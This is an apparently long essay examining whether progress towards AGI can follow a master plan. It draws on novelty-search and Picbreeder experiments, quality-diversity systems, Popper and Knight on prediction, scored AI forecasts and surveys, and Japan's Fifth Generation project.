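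For comparison, Lehman and Stanley ran the same algorithm with random scores, and with a score that rose as the robot's stopping point got closer to the goal in a straight line. In the harder of their two mazes, dead ends lead towards the goal and the true route first leads away from it. Novelty search solved this maze in 39 of 40 runs, goal-directed search in 3 and random selection in 4, so rewarding closeness to the goal worked no better than random selection. In the easier maze, novelty search and goal-directed search both succeeded every time, but goal-directed search had to test about three times as many robots. On a different task, novelty search produced two-legged robots that walked significantly further than those evolved to walk far.

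Lehman and Stanley built the hard maze to be deceptive, so their result shows that a reasonable-looking measure can be useless, but not how often this happens. The measure that failed was the robots' straight-line distance from the goal. Someone with a map could have scored them by their distance along the corridors instead, and that score would have led them to the goal. Aiming at a goal does no harm when the route is known, but nobody knows the route to AGI, and a benchmark score is more like straight-line distance.

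Rewarding novelty also has limits. Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls of the hard maze, so robots could wander into unlimited empty space. Novelty search solved the maze in 5 of 100 runs and goal-directed search in 2 of 100, a difference too small to be significant. Outside the maze, a robot can stop somewhere new every time by setting off at a slightly different angle, without learning anything about walls. Rewarding novelty works when new behaviour is hard to produce without new skill. Research often doesn't meet this condition, since anyone can write a program that nobody has written before.

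*Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search* notes that the method needs a description of behaviour made for the task, so someone has to decide which differences count. In the maze, the description was the robot's stopping point, which also determines success, so the designers had put some knowledge of the problem into the search without naming the goal. Lehman and Stanley found that recording 200 positions along the robot's path instead of one made no significant difference. Sorting the stopping points into only 16 squares made the search about three times slower, but it still nearly always succeeded. When they recorded only the distance to the goal, novelty search succeeded in just 11 of 40 runs, because robots at opposite ends of the maze could count as identical. A rough idea of which differences matter seems to be enough, but a bad one can hide the stepping stones again.

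### Breeding a skull

*Picbreeder* (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2011) describes a website of the same name where people chose which images to keep, with no formula to guide them. Visitors picked the images they liked from a set, and the program bred a new set from these with random changes. A small neural network produced each image by calculating the shade of each point from its position. Visitors could publish an image, and anyone could continue from it in their own direction, which the site called branching.

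Between August 2007 and August 2010 the site collected more than 7,500 images, 88.1% of which branched from an earlier one. The average session lasted about 20 generations, but the average image had about 151 generations of ancestors. The site as a whole had no target, but its users reached recognisable faces, fish, birds and landscapes. One line of descent led to a skull through images resembling a crescent, a doughnut and a dish.

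Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, used six of these images as targets. They kept the same evolutionary algorithm and kind of network, but replaced the human user with a formula that compared each candidate with the target point by point. They ran the algorithm 20 times for each target, for up to 30,000 generations of 150 images each.

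| Target | Generations to the original | Successful runs out of 20 | Functions in the original network | Average functions when re-evolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 | 6 | 19.5 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 7 | 20.3 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 10 | 18 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | 9 | none succeeded |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | 25 | none succeeded |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | 23 | none succeeded |

The line of images that led to the skull took 74 generations of 15 images, or 1,110 images. Each failed attempt to reproduce the skull went through 4.5 million.

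Woolley and Stanley attribute the failures to the ancestors of the original eye, which look nothing like an eye for roughly the first seven generations. A better formula for judging likeness would therefore have made matters worse, because it would have rejected these ancestors more firmly. They also note that when re-evolution succeeded, the resulting networks were about two to four times the size of the originals. Scoring by likeness rewards any small fix that makes one part of the picture more accurate, and these fixes accumulate in the network.

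The comparison is less fair than it looks, because Woolley and Stanley could choose the skull as a target only after somebody had found it. Picbreeder's users found thousands of images, but there are vastly more that they never came near. Their success shows that people without a target will find something striking, but not that they would often find a skull. Testing that would require restarting the website from nothing many times and counting how often a skull turned up. Woolley and Stanley themselves call it "virtually impossible" for a person to re-evolve the skull from scratch.

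They reply that the proper test of an evolutionary system is whether it keeps producing interesting things, and that nature never produced the same organism twice either. This is a good defence of Picbreeder, but it offers little to someone who wants one particular thing. How much undirected search helps with AGI depends on how many designs would count as AGI. If only one specific kind of mind would, the search might produce interesting things for centuries and never find it. If many different designs would, as Gruetzemacher and Paradice's mountain with many ways up suggests, the odds are better than they were for the skull.

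The experiment added a goal, but it also replaced people, who notice symmetry and the beginnings of a face, with a formula that compares shades of grey. Either change could explain part of the failure.

### The skull by the direct route

Fourteen years later, Stanley and Lehman returned to the skull with Kumar and Clune. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), they used gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, to train a network to draw it. Evolution tries random changes and keeps those that help, whereas gradient descent calculates how a small change to each connection would affect the error, then adjusts all the connections together to reduce it. This is about as pure a case of choosing the next step by closeness to the goal as one could design, and the network reproduced the skull almost perfectly.

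Training needed a suitable network, however. Kumar and colleagues first rebuilt the evolved network in regular layers with many more connections. When they trained the original, sparser network from random starting values, all three attempts got stuck. The layered design drew partly on the evolved skull, but they also succeeded with a more conventional network that used a single standard type of neuron.

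The 2011 failures therefore don't show that a search guided by likeness to the skull can't reach it. One method can easily reach a target that another can't, so whether a measure is deceptive depends on the search method used with it. This result matters for AI because developers train language models by gradient descent in very large networks, which have far more ways to improve than Picbreeder's small ones.

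Kumar and colleagues now claim that the route also affects the quality of what a searcher ends up with. They compared the insides of the two skull networks, which draw the same picture. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears early and both halves of the skull depend on it. Changing one connection may open the mouth or make the skull wink, but the picture usually still shows a skull. The trained network builds the two halves largely separately, and changing a connection tends to distort the picture in meaningless ways. They call the trained network's structure a fractured entangled representation because it stores one idea in several unconnected pieces, and ideas that should be independent interfere with each other. They found the same contrast in networks that draw a butterfly or an apple.

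They suspect that language models have this fault too, and that it does the most harm at the edge of human knowledge, where there is little data to learn from. In one of their examples, GPT-3, from 2020, could add up pencils, pens and erasers but got the same sum wrong with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 got it right, but they point out that it may have learned one general procedure for adding or may only have patches that cover more cases.

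The comparison with language models is the weakest part of the argument. A network trained on a single picture gains nothing from learning that skulls are generally symmetrical, whereas a language model sees arithmetic in millions of settings. Kumar and colleagues raise this problem and suggest training a network on many skulls to see whether the fault disappears. Language models have since produced new mathematics, where the fault should have done the most damage, so it can't be as crippling as Kumar and colleagues feared. Fractured knowledge may still exist in a milder form, and it could explain why the best models were inconsistent on the easy questions set by Kelly and colleagues, though so could other weaknesses.

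If a search without a goal leaves better structure behind, its products should also adapt better to new tasks. Experiments with mazes give this little support. In *Novelty Search Creates Robots with General Skills for Exploration* (2014), Velez and Clune evolved 50 robots that could solve the hard maze by novelty search and 50 by goal-directed search, which needed 306 runs to produce that many. They then moved both groups to a larger maze. The robots from novelty search explored much more of it than untrained ones did, but there was no significant difference between the two groups. In *How Evolvable in Novelty Search?* (2014), Shorten and Nitschke evolved populations in fairly easy mazes and then moved them to harder ones. The populations that had evolved towards a goal adapted better to the second maze. Closeness to the goal may have been a fair guide in the easy mazes, so the result is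 weak evidence about deceptive ones, but it does count against any general rule that pursuing a goal leaves a worse basis for later work.

### Picbreeder without people

*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) helps to separate the two changes that Woolley and Stanley made together. It describes a rebuilt version of Picbreeder in which vision-language models, which take in images as well as text, replaced the users. The models had no target and chose which images to breed, publishing one at the end of each session. They also rated each other's work and branched from it. Each run lasted 2,000 sessions.

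The models' images were less varied than the human users'. On a measure of visual variety within a collection, the human collection scored 0.681 and the models' scored 0.614, almost the same as the 0.612 from choosing entirely at random. The models made more recognisable objects than random choice did, but they tended to publish dozens of small variations on one form. Giving them more of the session's history didn't reliably improve their results, and at one setting they kept producing near-photographic soda cans seen from above. In one human line of descent, a face became an eye, then a frog and then a car, while a comparable line from the models went through a car seat, a dashboard and a bonnet ornament before reaching a car.

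So removing the goal wasn't enough to reproduce what happened on the original site. Some of the site's success must have come from its users, either from their taste or from how much they differed from one another. Earle and colleagues found some evidence that the differences mattered. When they gave the models a pool of 1,000 invented personalities, the score for variety in appearance rose to 0.665, and a measure of variety in subject matter slightly exceeded the human figure. Part of this gain wasn't meaningful, because 10% to 20% of the images in the collections from large pools were noisy patterns that depicted nothing. The experiments mostly used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have surpassed, although its immediate successor did worse at this task.

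### Whether a research field searches like this

Unlike these algorithms, a scientist can think about an indirect route before taking it. Sutton and colleagues put learned step sizes at the start of the Alberta Plan because later steps use them, although an algorithm that sets its own step sizes looks nothing like a mind and would add no points to an AGI score. Anyone who works backwards from a goal chooses steps by what depends on them rather than by how much they resemble the goal. Stanley and Lehman's argument is therefore strongest against plans that choose steps by a score. It is weaker against a plan with reasons for its order, provided that those reasons are right.

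Reasoning helps only as far as people can predict the results of their actions. Picbreeder's users could reason, but those who arrived with a particular image in mind often found the site frustrating, as Woolley and Stanley report, because nobody could predict how a random change to a network would alter the picture. AI research lies somewhere between Picbreeder and a finger trap, which a person can understand after a minute's thought. Researchers can predict fairly well what a larger version of a familiar system will do, but much less well what a new kind of system will do.

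Research is also far more expensive than moving a simulated robot. In the runs that succeeded, novelty search tested about 35,000 robots on average before one solved the hard maze. A laboratory can run thousands of small experiments, but it can't train thousands of frontier models to see which ones behave in an unfamiliar way. The more each attempt costs, the more researchers need even an unreliable guess about where to look.

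Gradient descent doesn't carry over to a whole field either. It reached the skull because a computer could calculate how a slight change in each connection would affect the error, and nobody can do the same for research projects and progress towards AGI. Funders try things and keep those whose results seem promising, which is closer to the evolutionary search that failed.

A research field resembles Picbreeder most in having many members who want different things. Individual Picbreeder users sometimes had a goal in mind, but there was no goal that everyone shared. The site also kept every published image, so one person's dead end was available to the next. Scientific journals preserve earlier work in a similar way. Neural networks survived the decades when industry preferred expert systems because a few people kept working on them and could still read the earlier research. One laboratory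 with a firm goal doesn't threaten this arrangement, but a master plan that everyone has to follow would, because it would mean judging every project by the same measure and closing the ones that scored badly.

### Keeping the goal and the variety

Secretan and colleagues conclude from Picbreeder's records that it makes sense to promote promising images but also to keep all the others. Images that users had top-rated produced an average of 0.37 top-rated children each, about four times the average of 0.09 for images in general. Yet most top-rated images came from parents that were not top-rated. Breeding only from top-rated images would have given a better success rate per image but lost most of the best results.

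Quality-diversity algorithms turn this into a procedure. One of the best known, MAP-Elites, divides possible behaviours into a grid and keeps the best candidate found so far in each cell. A new candidate competes only with the one already in its cell. For example, if the grid sorts walking robots by how much they use each leg, a slow robot that hops on one leg is kept until a faster one-legged hopper is found, even if every two-legged robot is faster. The hopper can still be used as a parent, and its descendants may end up in quite different cells. According to Earle and colleagues, adding this kind of search helps evolution re-create known Picbreeder images, a task at which evolution towards a single goal fails.

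Developers now use similar methods to improve software, with language models making the changes. In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, language models propose edits to a program, an automatic test scores the result, and the system keeps a varied store of earlier programs to build on. The Darwin Gödel Machine, from the same year, is a coding agent that rewrites its own code. It keeps an archive of its earlier versions and builds new ones from them, favoring those with high scores but leaving mediocre ones eligible. In the paper that introduced it, its success rate on SWE-bench, a test of real software repairs, rose from 20% to 50%. A variant that had no archive and always built on its latest version did significantly worse.

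These systems can automatically score each new program soon after it appears, and storing the low scorers takes almost no resources. A research field has no automatic test for closeness to AGI, and continuing an unpromising approach means paying people to keep working on it.

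## Predicting discoveries and their dates

A master plan needs dates as well as steps. When a step is a piece of research, its date is a prediction that somebody will have made a discovery by then. The philosopher Karl Popper believed he had proved that nobody can make such predictions. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) he attacked the belief that history follows laws from which people can work out its next stages. He called this belief historicism, and his targets included Marx and Hegel. As *Can we predict the future course of history?* recounts, Popper wrote in the preface that his older arguments had shown only that historicism was a poor method, but that he had since managed to refute it. An article in Mises Wire sets out the refutation in three steps:

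1. The growth of human knowledge influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational methods, how human knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

It is hard to deny that knowledge influences history, but it affects some developments more than others. The number of 70-year-olds in 2050, for example, depends mostly on people who are already alive. Popper accepted in the same preface that his argument covers only developments that new knowledge affects. This exception doesn't help someone planning for AGI, because most of the steps are themselves discoveries.

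You On AI Encyclopedia's *The Poverty of Historicism* summarises Popper's argument that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge, because people who could predict what they will know tomorrow would already know it today. The transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's language models, is an example. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, reports the AI researcher Sholto Douglas's view that people could have invented it two years earlier. Anyone who had predicted the transformer in full detail in 2015 would have invented it by doing so.

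This shows that nobody can state the content of a discovery before somebody makes it, but it doesn't rule out other predictions. In 2015 a researcher could have predicted that someone would find a better way for networks to handle long texts within five years, without knowing what it would be. Mathematicians can bet on whether a famous conjecture will be settled by 2030 without knowing whether it is true. People can also predict that a steady trend will continue without knowing which small improvements will come next.

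Popper distrusted trends because they depend on conditions that can change, and he denied that watching a unique process reveals its future. In a passage quoted by Farnam Street, he says that even the most careful observation of one caterpillar won't help someone foresee the butterfly. People can predict butterflies because they have seen what happened to other caterpillars, but AI has developed only once. This is a good reason to be wary of trends, but finding out whether trend forecasts work in practice requires checking their track record.

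Popper's argument matters most for a plan's later steps. A planner can put a date on "find an algorithm that invents useful features" because that step names a problem without specifying the solution. But the details of a later step that uses the algorithm depend on what the algorithm turns out to be, so nobody can fill them in beforehand. Sutton and colleagues seem to have accepted this when they expected the later steps of the Alberta Plan to change.

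### Risk and uncertainty

The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), and the distinction helps to sort the dates in a plan. Risk means that people know the probabilities. For example, a champagne maker can't tell which bottles will burst, but knows from experience roughly what share will, and can treat the loss as an ordinary cost. People facing uncertainty don't know the probabilities, usually because the situation is too unlike anything they could count.

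An AGI schedule includes both construction and discovery. Builders have finished enough data centres to estimate how often one runs a year late, but no one has gone from language models to AGI before, so there is no record of how long it takes. Forecasters still give percentages, but these express degrees of belief, and the normal way to check them is to compare many forecasts with what happened. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about a fifth of the events they call 20% likely will happen. AGI will arrive at most once, so forecasts of its arrival can't be checked this way. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of the field. The next best option is to check forecasts of smaller advances whose dates have passed.

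### Scoring a forecast from 2017

In December 2024, during a legal dispute with its co-founder Elon Musk, OpenAI published a set of old emails in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024). In an email to Musk and Greg Brockman dated 12 July 2017, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's research director, expected that within three years (by July 2020) robotics would be completely solved, AI would prove a long-unsolved theorem, AI would consistently win programming contests, and chatbots would be convincing, though none would pass the Turing test.

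| Prediction | When it came true | Years after the email (forecast: 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing chatbots | November 2022, with ChatGPT | 5.4 |
| Consistent wins in programming contests | September 2025 at the earliest | 8.2 or more |
| Proof of a long-standing open theorem | 2026 | about 9 |
| Robotics completely solved | Not by December 2026 | more than 9.4 |

Some of these dates depend on how the predictions are read. In September 2025 an OpenAI system solved all twelve problems at the world finals of the main university programming contest, where the best human team solved eleven. But two months earlier a human programmer had beaten an OpenAI model at a contest in Tokyo, so "consistently" can't apply before that September. As for theorems, a program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, in 1996, but Sutskever presumably meant a system that learns.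 In 2026, as Patel recounts, such systems began solving open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and went on to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven with a million-dollar reward, in 88 hours. Robotics is the clearest miss. In late November 2026 the researcher Ege Erdil still only predicted that AI would control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed by the next year.

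The four came true in the reverse of the order in which Sutskever listed them, and robotics is still to come. He didn't offer the list as a sequence, but anyone who had treated it as one would have had the order backwards.

Sutskever also wrote that in as little as four years each overnight experiment would use so much computing power that, given the right algorithm, there was a real chance of waking up to AGI. Finding the algorithm would take another two to four years, which puts AGI between 2023 and 2025 at the earliest. Brockman, who received the email, suggested in September 2026 that the "AGI era" had begun. By that loose standard the AGI date was off by only a year or so, but the intermediate predictions were off by more. If OpenAI had used them as milestones, a manager checking progress in July 2020 would have found that the company had missed all four, and might have cancelled the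 work two years before ChatGPT.

The forecast was also less accurate in its specifics than in its general direction. Sutskever listed several ideas that were still missing, such as how to make a system curious. He expected people with enough hardware to find some solution, and that prediction has held up fairly well. But the route he named in the email was agents competing with each other in a simulated world, and the breakthrough came from models trained on text.

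OpenAI's forecasts in the same emails for the following weeks varied in accuracy. In June 2017 Sutskever gave his team one month to master the one-against-one version of the video game Dota 2, and it took two. In July he promised that adversarial examples, slightly altered inputs that fool a neural network, would be completely solved by the end of August, but researchers were still working on them years later. The team already had a method for Dota that improved with more computing power, but no such method for adversarial examples.

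This email came from one person who was asking for money, which tends to encourage optimism. OpenAI also had its own reasons for publishing it.

### Larger records, with errors in both directions

A broader test comes from a tournament that ran from June to October 2022. As the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains, its 169 participants were a mix of experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting. They gave probabilities on questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to persuade each other. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

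| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

An event with a 9% chance happens fairly often, so one row would be weak evidence. The superforecasters' figures would put the chance of all four outcomes at about 1 in 32,000 if the outcomes were independent, but they were not, because a single mistaken belief about the speed of AI progress would explain every row.

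The same people were too optimistic about climate technology, so forecasters are not generally too cautious about technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, sixty times the real amount.

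Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than the public. But individual forecasters didn't beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such rules. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't beat extending the trend. Accuracy on these questions wasn't significantly related to people's views on long-term risks, so a planner can't use it to choose whose distant forecasts to trust. The next batch of questions comes due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.

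An older study suggests that trends also help forecasters over longer periods. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred technical innovations that they thought very likely by the year 2000. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Richard Albright (2002) reported a panel's judgment that fewer than half of the predictions had come true on time, but about 80% of those in computing and communications had. Costs in those fields had fallen steadily for a long time, which gave Kahn and Wiener a trend to extrapolate.

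One-year forecasts have done reasonably well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast was mostly accurate for a set of tests related to AI research. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the same forecasters underestimated how fast AI companies' revenue would grow and overestimated how much the public would care about AI.

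Over slightly longer periods, most people have recently underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions by several groups, and his own, with progress over the previous 18 months. In August 2025 he had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd found that only the leaders of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and only slightly, since what they expected in six months took between six and 18. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) reports a much worse record, with four misses among five settled predictions. The misses include Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021 and Musk's that AI would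 be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The ledger deliberately collects the loudest predictions, so it reflects bold claims more than expert opinion.

Forecasts of when AI would prove major mathematical results have been wrong in both directions. Sutskever expected AI to prove a long-standing theorem by 2020. In a December 2024 survey, over 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve something harder, an open problem of the Millennium kind, and their median answer was about 2054. Todd reports that AI solved such a problem in September 2026, less than two years after the survey. That was about six years later than Sutskever expected and almost 28 years earlier than the researchers' median answer.

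### How the survey dates moved

Surveys of researchers are the longest-running source of forecasts about AGI itself. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which the median respondent gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2040 to 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. The largest series comes from the research group AI Impacts, which in 2022 surveyed about 700 people who had published at two leading AI conferences, and in October 2023 surveyed 2,778 who had published at six venues. Respondents in 2022 gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. In the 2023 survey, 14 months later, that date moved 13 years earlier, to 2047.

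AI did advance quickly in those months, and ChatGPT appeared in the middle of them. But the answers also depend heavily on the wording. The researchers who gave 2047 for when machines could do every task gave 2116 for when every occupation could be fully automated. Sarma and colleagues say that the later date requires economic deployment as well as ability, but the survey asked when automation would become feasible, and a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. As 80,000 Hours points out in *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the median respondent also gave a 25% chance of machines doing every task by the early 2030s, but only a 5% chance of an AI doing an AI researcher's job by 2033. These can't both be right, because an AI researcher's job is made up of tasks.

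The published dates also depend partly on the analysts' choices. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. The analysts fit a curve to each person's three points and then combine thousands of curves into one. Both steps require judgement, which readers can't see from a date like "2047".

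### Adding up five uncertain steps

Planners can estimate every step reasonably well and still get a bad date for the whole plan. Suppose a plan has five steps, each of which must wait for the one before. Each step has a median duration of two years, meaning the step is equally likely to take more or less time than that. The planners think they could easily be wrong by a factor of two, so each step has about a two-in-three chance of taking between one and four years. A lognormal distribution describes this kind of error, in which taking half as long is as likely as taking twice as long. Adding the five medians gives ten years.

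That total is too early. A step that goes twice as fast as expected saves one year, while a step that goes half as fast costs two. No step can save more than two years, but there is no limit to how late it can be. The average duration is therefore longer than the median:

mean of one step = 2 × e^(σ²/2) ≈ 2.54 years, where σ = ln 2 ≈ 0.693

The five steps together take 12.7 years on average. The time for each step has a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of about 2.0 years. If the errors are independent, slow steps and fast ones partly cancel out, so the standard deviation of the total is √5 × 2.0, or about 4.5 years. The chance of finishing within the planners' ten years is about 30%.

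If the errors are fully shared, every step is wrong by the same factor, so the errors don't cancel out. The plan then has a two-in-three chance of taking between 5 and 20 years. The mean is still 12.7 years, but the standard deviation rises to about 10. Ten years is now the correct median, but a planner who quotes only that number hides how wide the range is.

Whether errors are shared also determines how planners should react to a delay. Suppose the first step takes four years instead of two. If the errors are independent, planners have learned nothing about the other four steps, which together will still take about 10 years on average, for a total of 14. If the errors are fully shared, they should expect every step to take four years, for a total of 20.

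Errors in AI forecasts seem closer to shared than independent. Sutskever's four predictions were all too early, and the superforecasters' four were all too cautious. Factors such as money, computing power and help from AI itself tend to speed up or slow down different areas of AI together. That makes a schedule with one date per step misleading, even if each date is a fair guess.

### What forecasters expected in late 2026

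By late 2026 several well-informed people expected AI beyond the human level within a few years, while others expected it to take decades:

- Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, wrote on 13 November that by 2030 AI would be at least as good as the best human experts in every field. Earlier in the year he would have said that this was at least the better part of a decade away. What changed his mind was mainly the speed of progress in mathematics, and he thinks AI research suits AI for the same reason, because it is easy to check whether an idea worked.
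- Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expected AI in 2027 that a company would rather keep than all of its human researchers. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that before 2028 AI would be able to automate all white-collar work.
- Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows development down, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.
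- Erdil, who works at Google DeepMind, debated Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Lifland's co-authors. As Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, summarises it, Erdil gave about a 20% chance of AI surpassing every human expert before 2029 through an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI. Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.
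- A panel of experts and superforecasters had a median of 2050, according to Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean-language article. The panel answered in April and May, before the mathematical results of the autumn. Its definition of AGI was AI that outdoes the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical work, for no more than five times the cost.

Much of the range from 2027 to 2050 comes from differences in what people are predicting. Lee points out that the State of AI Report, a prominent annual review, predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI, so the prediction can't be scored. But Erdil and Kokotajlo were answering the same question with the same evidence and still disagreed, mainly because Erdil doubted that AI could keep speeding up AI research by orders of magnitude with a fixed supply of computing power.

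The short forecasts also depend on discoveries that nobody has made. Patel (2026) still maintains in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that models lack some basic abilities to learn, which limits their usefulness at work. Kokotajlo expects weaknesses like these to disappear once AI has taken over AI research. His prediction is compatible with Popper's argument because it doesn't specify the solution, but a planner can't turn it into a list of tasks.

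These dates change quickly. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. The November change was larger, and its biggest single cause was a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was responsible for a 1.7-fold speed-up. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at under 4%. A plan based on their spring dates would therefore have been out of date by the autumn.

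Planners can still use forecasts that disagree if they don't need a single date. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and prevents a loss only if superintelligence arrives before 2029. Someone who accepts Erdil's 20% should pay for it if the loss would exceed $5 million, and someone who accepts a 50% chance should pay if it would exceed $2 million. They would disagree only if the loss were between $2 million and $5 million.

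However, a probability alone doesn't show whether the precaution would work. Sarma and colleagues complain that officials can learn little from a 20% forecast about whether their actions would change it, and they ask forecasters for conditional estimates, such as how the dates would move under a different investment policy. They also suggest basing different decisions on different evidence, so that governments fund research whatever the date, strengthen safeguards when AI shows a new dangerous ability, and help workers when job losses appear in the data. Waiting for evidence works only if governments can respond quickly. A government that needs four years to train inspectors has to start four years before it needs them, which could mean starting immediately or in the 2040s, based on the forecasts of late 2026.

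## Large programmes run from a single plan

A master plan needs someone with the authority to make people follow it, and governments have more of that authority than most organisations. In the 1980s, Japan spent over $400 million and the United States $1 billion on planned programmes to advance towards intelligent machines. Neither programme produced the planned machines, although both met many of their technical targets.

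### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Between 1979 and 1981 about a hundred experts met more than a hundred times to plan a new kind of computer for Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI). They called it the fifth generation because it would come after machines built from vacuum tubes, transistors and two generations of microchips. *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993) reproduces an account of the project by Koichi Furukawa of Keio University. The computer would store knowledge as facts and rules and draw conclusions from them, using about a thousand processors at once. The target was 100 million to 1 billion logical inferences per second. The planners allowed three years for basic technologies, four for subsystems and three for a complete prototype.

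Work began in 1982 at a new institute, ICOT. It took eleven years instead of ten and cost about 54 billion yen. In *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, Ishikawa (1993) converts this to $417 million and puts the number of young engineers at around 100.

The project relied on logic programming, in which a programmer states facts and rules and the computer searches for what follows from them. ICOT's *Aim of the Project* describes logical inference from stored knowledge as the core of future "knowledge information processing". According to a critical account, *Inconsistency Robustness in Logic Programs* (2009), logic programming attracted MITI partly because Japan wanted to answer the charge that it only copied American computers, and most of the work on logic programming came from outside the United States.

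ICOT started with Prolog, the best-known logic programming language, and soon ran into what Furukawa calls a serious problem. Prolog answers a question by trying one rule, and if that fails, it undoes the attempt and tries another. Undoing is awkward when many processors run at once, because others may already have acted on the result, and Prolog had no built-in way to handle this. ICOT researcher Kazunori Ueda therefore designed a new language, GHC, in which each rule starts with a test called a guard. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022) explains that languages of this type run only the first rule whose guard succeeds. They can use many processors, but they lack the automatic search that had made Prolog attractive for reasoning.

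Furukawa considers GHC the project's most important achievement, since a common language based on it let the hardware and software teams work separately. GHC was a good fix, but it was needed because MITI had based the whole project on logic programming before anyone knew whether it would run well on a thousand processors, and the original version would not.

The hardware caused more lasting trouble. ICOT built special machines for its language while ordinary processors got faster every year. In *ICOT Evaluation Report*, Tick (1992) concedes that critics could call this a naive attempt to leapfrog ordinary processors. ICOT's larger programs ran only on its own machines, so hardly anyone else could use them. In 1993 the government began a two-year follow-on project to move the software to ordinary Unix computers.

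Evaluators of the Fifth Generation project were generous. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, judged it an outstanding success. *Some Reflections on the Fifth Generation Project*, a Swedish evaluation, found that the technical results exceeded expectations but that the work was unfinished. Shapiro (1992) reported that ICOT had reached its technical goals. Its applications had shown the approach was practical, but not that it was better than the alternatives. Shapiro attributed the lack of evidence that it was better partly to a lack of time, but more to the fact that ICOT had developed applications in an artificial setting instead of leaving them to people who needed them.

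Most of these evaluators had built their careers on logic programming. Bibel had shared the ICOT leadership's vision since 1979, and Shapiro had designed one of the languages that led to GHC. Shapiro joked that the evaluation workshop resembled "psychological warfare" by a "Logic Programming Mafia" against the two MITI officials present. They are good witnesses to what ICOT built but less reliable judges of whether it was worth building. Still, some speakers at the workshop told the officials that spending so much on hardware had been a mistake, and this criticism is more convincing because it came from supporters of the project.

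ICOT's clearest lasting benefit was its effect on the people involved. Tick, who worked there for a year, describes engineers from rival companies cooperating, using email and publishing abroad, which were all unusual in Japanese industry at the time. ICOT also produced an unusually large number of PhDs, and several of its researchers became professors. Tick thought a permanent research institute could provide the same benefits without having to deliver advanced products by a deadline. If so, the benefits came more from ICOT's money and openness than from its ten-year plan.

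### Strategic Computing

The Fifth Generation project alarmed the US Congress, which helped DARPA, the American defence research agency, get money for its own programme. The programme ran from 1983 to 1993. Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, describe it as "a master plan for an entire campaign". DARPA commissioned their history and then withdrew its funding. They never got full access to the agency's records, but they interviewed many of the people involved.

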